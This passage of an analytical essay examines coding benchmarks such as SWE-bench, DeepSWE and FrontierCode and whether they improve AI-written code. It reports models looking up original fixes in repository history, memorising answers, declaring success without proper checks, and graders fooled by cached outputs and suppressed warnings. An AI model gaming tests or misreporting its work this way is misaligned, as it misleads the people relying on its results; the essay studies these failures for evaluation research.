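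For commercial models, the evidence is indirect. Brand and Denain found that developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others. DeepSeek, for example, reported 57.6% for one of its models, but the same model scored 33% with Brand and Denain's scaffold. The gap suggests that DeepSeek worked on this kind of task during development, though one scaffold may just be better. The leading laboratories have said too little about their training tasks for outsiders to know how many resemble SWE-bench.

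### Why OpenAI gave up on two versions of it

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

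The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular implementation. In one task, the model has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

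OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

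The later scores make this problem look larger. The audit implies that about 82 (59.4% of 138) of the 500 tasks are faulty. A system that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82. A strong model can sometimes guess a function's name from the surrounding code, but it would struggle to pass so many faulty tasks without some knowledge of the fixes. Brand and Denain earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks, or 25 to 50, were faulty. Even on that estimate, the system must have passed at least 10 to 35 of them.

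OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some faults lower scores and others raise them. Human reviewers concluded that in 9.4% of the tasks, the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass.

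Some models also found the answers inside the test environment. SWE-bench Pro's containers held each project's full version history, including the original fix. As VentureBeat reported in May 2026, an audit by the startup Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.7 had looked up the fix in about 18% of the passing attempts the audit reviewed, and Claude Opus 4.6 in about 25%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this.

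Such faults do more harm in training than on a leaderboard. A developer who turned similar tasks into rewards would penalize correct solutions for using a function name the tests don't expect, and would reward a model for finding the answer in the project's history. The benchmark was easy to copy because its graders take few resources to run, but those graders also made the copies unreliable.

### How much of the improvement is real

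The DeepSWE benchmark makes it easier to tell whether a model can solve a task or is remembering the solution. (It is unrelated to the training system of the same name in Masud and colleagues' survey.) Datacurve wrote its 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source repositories. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the solutions were never added to those projects, and hand-written graders check the program's behaviour rather than its implementation.

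The table compares it with SWE-bench Pro, using Datacurve's figures as VentureBeat reports them. The first three rows are averages.

| | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added by the reference solution | 120 | 668 |
| Files changed | 5 | 7 |
| Length of the prompt, in characters | 4,614 | 2,158 |
| Correct solutions rejected | 24% | 1.1% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 8.5% | 0.3% |

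The error rates come from a language model that judged attempts at 30 tasks from each benchmark, and Datacurve had an interest in the outcome. But OpenAI's audit independently found many faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro.

In Kadam's single-attempt runs, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.2% of DeepSWE's tasks, Gemini 4 Argon 76.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol 76.6%. Kadam dates the tasks' release to July 2026, a month after Opus 5.5's training data ends. However, VentureBeat reported in May that Datacurve had put the full dataset on GitHub. The July date may refer to the revised version that Kadam used. Opus 5.5 could therefore have seen many of the tasks during training, and so could the other two models, whose developers don't state when their training data ends.

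The results from the launch in May are better evidence. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, and it can't have memorized them because it was finished before they were public. Scoring 70% on tasks that take hundreds of lines of new code requires real ability. Claude 2 failed 98% of much smaller tasks, so a model like it would almost certainly have solved very few of these. Most of the progress since 2023 is therefore probably real, though the last part of the rise on SWE-bench Verified is doubtful.

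Progress carried over better for some models than for others. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro but zero on DeepSWE. Its developers may have trained it on tasks too similar to those in SWE-bench Pro, or DeepSWE's tasks may be too large for a small model.

This history doesn't prove that SWE-bench caused the improvement. Developers also had larger models, more computing power and customers who wanted working agents, and nobody can rerun those three years without the benchmark. The history is consistent with the first three steps of the chain but provides little evidence about the fourth. SWE-bench grades the bug fix requested in the prompt, while a quality benchmark would have to change something that most prompts don't mention.

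### What a quality benchmark would need

A benchmark needs room for improvement, because developers can't compete on a score that everyone already has. But a model learns little from training on tasks that are too hard. With GRPO, a pass/fail reward and groups of eight attempts, a model that solves a task 1% of the time fails every attempt in 92% of groups, and every advantage in those groups is zero.

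Grading a hard benchmark in parts is one way to make it usable. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives an agent 5 to 15 requests in a row, each building on the agent's own earlier code. A task counts as solved only if every step passes. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, solved 18.5%, and 38 of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. Tasks average 8.3 steps, so a model with an independent 82% chance of passing each step would score about the same. Because the benchmark grades every step separately, a similar training task could reward progress long before the model completes a whole project.

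Multi-step SWE mostly grades a program's external behavior, so that correct solutions aren't penalized for their internal structure. It is therefore not a direct measure of code quality. Poor structure may make later steps harder, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often that happens. Zeng and colleagues report that failing agents often stopped early and declared success after checking their work only against their own expectations, so some of the low score is due to careless checking rather than design.

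Grading also has to be quick and reliable enough to repeat during training. In Multi-step SWE, an agent has two to four hours for each step, so an average task can take 17 to 33 hours. Eight attempts at one task, as in the earlier GRPO examples, could take 133 to 266 hours of agent time. Checking the graders also takes human time. Each Multi-step SWE task went through two rounds of expert review before it was added to the benchmark. For SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks that OpenAI's automated filter had flagged, a total of 1,430 reviews to find out which tasks were sound.

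The most direct quality measure in Multi-step SWE is speed, which 18 of its tasks grade with the formula

reward = c × v

where c is 1 if the program's output is still correct and v is 1 if the speedup exceeds that of a reference solution. Either failure makes the reward zero. Before the benchmark's release, Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders. A program that stored its earlier answers appeared to run an encryption function 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. They now change the inputs on every timed call. In another task, which required removing outdated features, a change to the configuration hid the warnings and passed the check. They fixed this by capturing the warnings inside the running program. A developer who wants to train on similar tasks would need defences of this kind for every grader.

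SWE-bench was easy to copy because it used ready-made tests, but for maintainability somebody has to write each rubric. Grading may be less of an obstacle. Kadam had a separate LLM judge rescore about a third of the submissions to FrontierCode, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.86. This suggests that the grading is consistent, but the two language models could share the same blind spots.

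A benchmark also has to score quality when the prompt doesn't ask for it. If every prompt in a benchmark asks for readable code, developers who train on similar prompts will reward their models for following that instruction. The models' code may then become more readable only when the prompt asks for it. Benchmarks like RACE and NoFunEval carry this risk.

A single line in a prompt can greatly change how an agent works. SWE-bench Pro's prompt tells agents not to modify any tests. With that prompt, according to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and ran new tests in 28% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 18%. On DeepSWE, where agents were neither asked to write tests nor discouraged from it, both did so in more than 80%. The tasks differ in other ways too, but a benchmark with the first prompt would poorly represent how these models normally work.

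Kadam's retrained Gemma models suggest that rewarding quality can change a model's default behaviour, at least for faults an analyzer can detect. Whether the same is true of program structure is still an open question.

Finally, the tasks have to stay out of training data. A model that has memorized a tidy solution to one task will score well on it without writing tidier code elsewhere. OpenAI suggests putting published tasks behind passwords and marking them with unique strings so that developers can filter them out. It also favors tasks that experts write privately. Without such measures, new tasks can lose their protection quickly. DeepSWE's tasks were new to every model at launch but not to models trained afterwards.

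However, a secret benchmark is harder to imitate, because developers who can't see any tasks or criteria don't know what to build. The best compromise is probably to publish the grading method and a few examples while keeping the scored tasks private. Developers could then write their own tasks in the same style, and the private tasks would show whether any improvement carried over.

### Whether developers have a reason to care

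A benchmark could meet all of these requirements and still have no effect if better code doesn't help AI companies sell their models. Choi (2026), in *Slop Is Not Necessarily The Future*, argues that better code will help. An agent reads less of a well-organized program before changing it and writes fewer new lines, so it uses fewer tokens, and the savings grow with the codebase. Choi expects competition to favor the models that help developers ship reliable features fastest, and thinks those will be the models that write simple code.

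The essay appeared on the website of Greptile, a company that sells AI code review and so benefits from concern about code quality. It reports that among developers who use Greptile, lines of code per developer rose from 6,032 to 20,972 between June 2025 and June 2026, and the median pull request grew from 68 changed lines to 122. These figures don't show that the code got worse, or that customers have started to prefer models that write less of it.

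The strength of the incentive depends on who pays for the tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a messy program costs $10 in tokens to write and $3 for each later change, while a clean one costs $14 to write and $2 per change. The clean program is cheaper overall from the fifth change on, and after 20 changes the customer has paid $54 for it, compared with $70 for the messy one. But a laboratory that charges by the token earns $16 more from the messy program, provided the customer doesn't switch to a competitor. Choi acknowledges that laboratories get paid per token. With a fixed monthly subscription, the laboratory bears the cost of extra tokens, so it has a more direct reason to train models that write compact code.

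The savings may also be smaller than Choi expects. In SlopCodeBench, a program's length predicted the cost of the next change better than its structure did, so over a few changes most of the savings would come from shorter code. A market that rewards low token costs might remove padding long before it much improves poor structure.

The main reply to Choi is that buyers notice speed first and deal with maintenance later. In He and colleagues' study of Cursor, nearly all of the extra output came in the first two months, but the added complexity remained. A company that tries an agent for a month would see the benefit and miss most of the extra maintenance work. By the time that work slows development, the code may belong to a different team, and nobody can easily tell how much of the delay comes from the agent's early decisions.

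Even people who see the problem may put up with it. Choi quotes Karpathy, who complained that agents bloat abstractions and copy blocks of code but added, "at this point I stopped fighting it too hard and just moved on." In a Hacker News discussion of the essay, one commenter predicted that managers would not pay for good code when a $200 monthly subscription buys code that is good enough. In *Slopcode Civilization*, apxhard reports a similar fear among developers that code nobody understands will win because it is cheaper and quicker to produce.

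Another commenter in the same discussion objected that economic pressure for good code doesn't guarantee that anyone will manage to produce it. The training experiments with small models partly address this objection for simple faults such as unsafe database queries, but not for the design of large systems.

A trusted benchmark could weaken the case against Choi, because it would give buyers information about quality before they choose a model. VentureBeat notes that companies already use benchmark scores to decide which coding tools to buy. But buyers would need a reason to believe a higher quality score means lower costs later. The most convincing evidence would come from teams that used different models on similar projects and recorded, a year later, how long changes took and how often those changes broke something.

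## Have models improved since benchmarks began to measure quality?

FrontierCode offers the clearest record so far, because Cognition has run many leading models on it since June 2026. The top score on its main set of tasks rose from 34.3% at launch to 54.6% by early October. A revision of the benchmark added about 12 points, and a model whose results Anthropic published the day after the launch added another 7. Models released since then account for the remaining gain of about one point.

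### How FrontierCode grades a change

RACE and NoFunEval measured code quality earlier, on much smaller pieces of code, although Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, calls FrontierCode the first benchmark to do so. FrontierCode's new standard is whether a project's own maintainers would merge the change. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for repositories they look after, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

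In FrontierCode, the agent gets a short request, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, together with the project's general rules for testing, formatting and style. It has to infer whatever else the maintainers expect. Because the prompt includes those rules, the benchmark measures how a model behaves when given written guidelines, which is not quite its default behaviour.

Cognition grades six things:

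| What it grades | How |
|---|---|
| Whether the change solves the problem | Hidden tests |
| Whether it breaks anything else | Commands that must finish without an error |
| Whether it builds and passes the project's style checks | Commands that must finish without an error |
| Whether the agent's own tests are meaningful | Running those tests on the old code |
| Whether it stays within the task | Limits on which files and how many lines may change |
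| Whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions | An LLM judge |

The fourth check runs the agent's new tests on the original code, where they should fail because that code doesn't yet do what the task asks. If the task were to add Germany to the parcel example, a test of the price to a German address would fail on the old code. A test of British prices would pass, so it wouldn't test the change. A test that always fails would also satisfy this check, so the check is only useful alongside others.

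The scope limits are mostly automatic. They list the files the agent may or may not edit and cap the number of changed lines. Where a line count is too crude, a language model checks the scope of the edit, for example that it stays inside a single function.

Hidden tests can reject a correct solution because it uses a function name the tests don't expect, as happened with `get_annotation` in SWE-bench Verified. For open-ended tasks, Cognition has a language model adapt the tests, or the code around them, to the names and error messages the agent chose, and then runs the tests. The adapted tests should reject fewer correct solutions, but the language model could adapt a test in a way that hides a real error.

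Each criterion is either a blocker, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, or a non-blocker, such as a preference about readability. The score for one attempt is

score = b × (weight of the criteria met) / (total weight)

where b is 1 if the change clears every blocker and 0 otherwise. A change that clears the blockers and meets 90% of the criteria by weight scores 0.9. One that misses a single blocker scores 0, however good the rest is.

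Each task author also tried to pass their own criteria with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, and Cognition had Devin look for further tricks. To find criteria that were too strict, the author wrote a valid solution that differed from the official one. The author also had to write four solutions of varying quality and check that their rubric scores were spread between 0 and 100%. These steps remove the tricks that a few people and one agent thought of, but a model in training would make far more attempts and might find others.

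Cognition reports that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro, but elsewhere in the same post it says the 81% reduction applies to all grading errors. Outsiders can't easily check either claim because Cognition keeps the tasks private.

### How working code can fail

One task comes from jsonschema, a command-line tool written in C++. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. It then has to use this function for every warning in the program. Some warnings are several lines long, and there are two ways to handle them, shown here with invented messages:

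```cpp
// What the maintainer requires
LOG_WARNING() << "This option deletes labels.\n"
              << "Older programs may need them.\n";

// What Claude Opus 4.8 writes
LOG_WARNING() << "This option deletes labels.\n";
std::cerr << "Older programs may need them.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, so testing the program's output can't distinguish them. According to Cognition, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently chose the second. Using `LOG_WARNING()` for the whole message was a blocker, so it alone reduced the task's score to zero.

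If somebody later redirected `LOG_WARNING()` to a log file, the first line of each warning would go to the file and the rest would still go to standard error. As with the repeated price in `shipping_branches`, a future programmer would have to remember to edit several places.

The example also shows how much a score can depend on one maintainer's judgment. Another maintainer might have merged the change and asked for a correction later. A human contributor could make that correction in a few minutes after a review, but in FrontierCode, as in METR's study, the agent gets no review feedback.

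### What the launch scores measured

FrontierCode has three nested sets of tasks: Diamond (the 50 hardest), Main (the 100 hardest) and Extended (all 150). Cognition ran each model five times at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does, and reported the scores from the best level. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%.

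Because the sets are nested, their scores also imply scores on the easier tasks. If Opus 4.8's three scores all came from the same effort level, it scored about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. The 13.4% score covers only the hardest third of a difficult benchmark, so it is a poor estimate of how many ordinary changes a maintainer would accept.

Cognition also calculates a pass rate, the share of attempts that clear every blocker. Anthropic gives both numbers for three models in its system card for Claude Fable 5, a report on the model's tests that came out on June 9. These are the results on Main:

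| | Pass rate | Score | Score ÷ pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.2% | 25.5% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.3% | 34.3% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.8% | 46.3% | 95% |

The last column is the average score of the changes that clear the blockers. It is above 90% for all three models (barely, for GPT-5.5), so they differ mainly in how often they clear the blockers. If Fable 5's passing changes had scored the same on average as Opus 4.8's, Fable 5 would still have scored 44.9% overall. About 10.6 points of its 12-point lead therefore come from clearing the blockers more often. This fits Kadam's finding that the penalty for poor quality on FrontierCode was only 1 to 8 points.

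Anthropic describes the functional blockers as primarily hidden unit tests, so a rising score on FrontierCode may mostly mean that more of the code works. But at least one blocker, `LOG_WARNING()`, concerned quality, and these totals don't separate the two kinds of failure. A better measure of code quality would be the share of changes that pass the hidden tests but fail another blocker.

### How scores changed after the launch

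On June 30, Cognition (2026) warned in a post on X that coming adjustments to FrontierCode might slightly change how the models rank. On July 24, Anthropic reported results on version 1.1 of the benchmark in the system card for Claude Opus 5.

The revision raised Opus 4.8's score on Main from 34.3% to 46.5%, although the model was the same. Fable 5 gained less, from 46.3% to 53.5%, so its lead shrank from 12 points to 7. Part of Fable 5's gain may come from the effort level, since the June figure used the "xhigh" setting and the July figure used whichever setting was best.

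Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this version separates legitimate internet use from looking up a solution, and gives zero to runs that look one up. Zeroing runs can only lower a score, so something else must have raised it, perhaps corrected criteria, a better harness or more freedom to read documentation. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, which Epoch AI lists separately because its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones either.

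All scores below are from Cognition's runs of version 1.1 on the Main set. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, a page that tracks benchmark results, took the September models' scores from Cognition's data file on October 5.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 46.5% | Best level |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 53.5% | Best level |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 53.4% | Medium |
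| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 50.9% | Medium |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 53.3% | Max |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 54.6% | Medium |

The benchmark is very unlikely to have caused the largest step in this table, the 7 points between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 is dated May 28, eleven days before FrontierCode's launch, and Fable 5's results appeared one day after the launch. Somebody probably ran FrontierCode on Fable 5 before the launch, but evaluating a finished model doesn't train it.

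Since Fable 5, the top score has risen by 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. Each score averages 500 attempts (five for each of 100 tasks), which gives it a standard error of up to 2.2 points. A gap of about six points between two models would therefore be hard to explain by chance, but a gap of one or two points means little. The drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 could also be chance.

On the full set of 150 tasks, progress at the top has been just as slow. Cognition's *GPT-6 Astra is now available in Devin* (2026), published on September 3, ranks Astra second, within 0.4 points of Fable 5. So nearly three months after the launch, no newer model had beaten Fable 5, which was ready the day after the launch. Astra was 64% cheaper, however, so developers have made this level of quality more affordable.

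The benchmark may also have a ceiling below 100%. The July scores imply that Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got about 86%, 84% and 87% on the 50 easiest tasks, although Opus 5 did much better than the other two on the remaining 100. If some of the criteria are unclear or disputable, no model will get close to 100%. A score for human developers would help locate the ceiling, but Cognition's launch post doesn't include one. METR's own human baseline was well below 100%.

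Models further down the list may have improved more. Kimi K2.6, the best open model at launch, scored 16% on the original Main set, and its successor, Kimi K3, scored 44.2% on version 1.1. If the revision had added as much to K2.6's score as it did to Opus 4.8's, K3 would still be 16 points ahead. But most of that gain could come from writing working code more often.

All of these scores also depend on the harness. Cognition ran the September Claude models in Claude Code, Astra in OpenAI's Codex and Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent, so an update to one of these programs could change a score even if the model stayed the same.

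SlopCodeBench doesn't show a clear improvement among the best models either. The lowest erosion among the models added to its leaderboard is only 0.02 below that of GPT 5.5 with the ordinary prompt.

### Whether developers train towards it

At least one developer, Anthropic, now uses FrontierCode to compare its models with others. Its June and July system cards both include the benchmark in their summary tables, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5* quotes an early customer who cites version 1.1. Customers and developers are therefore paying some attention to the score, which is the first step if the benchmark is to influence training.

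Neither card's discussion of FrontierCode mentions training towards it. This is weak evidence, since developers disclose little about their rewards. The behaviour of Opus 5 is more informative. Anthropic reports that the model's score on the benchmark fell at effort levels above high because it made more changes than the task required, such as refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). A brief instruction to stay within the task recovered the lost performance on most of these tasks. If Anthropic had rewarded Opus 5 heavily for staying within limits like FrontierCode's, the model would probably not have needed the instruction.

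It is debatable whether the extra edits are a fault. Anthropic points out that the grader penalizes unnecessary changes even when they are high-quality or helpful. Suppose an agent has to add a fourth country to `shipping_branches`. It can write another five-line branch, which stays within the task, or replace the function with `shipping_table`, which goes beyond it. A strict limit on changed lines favors adding the branch, while SlopCodeBench's measure of erosion favors switching to the table. Training only towards FrontierCode could produce a model whose changes are each easy to merge but whose codebases get steadily worse.

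Imitating FrontierCode would also take a lot of labor. At 40 hours per task, its 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Yao and colleagues used more than 2,000 training tasks for APPS+ alone, which would take one person over 40 years at the same rate. Developers could save labor by having language models write the rubrics, but FrontierCode's criteria are valuable because they reflect the maintainers' judgment.

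Cognition is probably in the best position to train on such tasks, because it has the private rubrics and, according to its *Research* page, trains its own models for software engineering. It also has a conflict of interest, since it writes and grades the test and enters one of its own models, SWE-2. But it hasn't used that position to put SWE-2 at the top. The model scored 50.0% on version 1.1, behind at least seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

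### What would show that a benchmark caused an improvement

A jump in FrontierCode scores in 2027 wouldn't by itself show that the benchmark had any effect, because models will probably be more capable in general by then. The jump would have to be larger than the improvement that would have happened without the benchmark, and estimating that improvement requires a comparison group.

Benchmarks of correctness can serve as a rough one. If developers had shifted their training towards quality, scores on a quality benchmark should rise faster than scores on tests alone. Anthropic's July results allow this comparison for two successive models:

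| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Share of the distance to 100% gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 (Main) | 46.5% | 53.4% | 13% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 59.0% | 68.8% | 24% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2% | 79.2% | 32% |

The FrontierCode score rose more slowly than the other two. Opus 5 came out less than seven weeks after FrontierCode, so the benchmark had little time to affect it. The three scales also aren't strictly comparable. Researchers could repeat the comparison with models whose training began after June 2026. A sharp rise on FrontierCode with little change on DeepSWE would be evidence that developers had started to reward something besides passing tests.

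A laboratory could run a much stronger comparison by repeating the controlled small-model experiments at a larger scale. It would train two copies of the same model and include tasks like FrontierCode's in the reward for only one.

The tasks also have to be new to the models. FrontierCode's rubrics are private, but Anthropic says the tasks are derived from pull requests in open-source repositories. A later model may have seen the original change in its training data, or an agent may find it online. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates.

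Looking up fixes can raise scores by as much as the differences that people want to measure. When Cursor prevented agents from looking up the fixes in SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.7's score at low effort fell from 75.9% to 72.6%, and GPT-5.5's score at medium effort fell from 75.3% to 74.2%. The top score on FrontierCode 1.1 has risen by no more than the larger of those drops since June. A fair test would run the older and newer models on tasks that maintainers wrote after both models were finished, with the same benchmark version, harness and choice of effort levels.

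Finally, the improvement should appear on a measure independent of the benchmark. In Kadam's experiment, RL cut the analyzer warnings in Gemma's code without clearly raising its human ratings. Models trained towards FrontierCode could likewise learn to satisfy its graders without writing code that maintainers prefer. Researchers could check this with a blind review like METR's, using ordinary requests that leave out the project's guidelines. They could also measure erosion over a long series of changes, since FrontierCode doesn't reward models for limiting it.

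For such a review to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the merge rate from 40% to 50%, maintainers would need to judge about 380 independent changes from each of the two models. METR's maintainers reviewed fewer than that for all five models combined.
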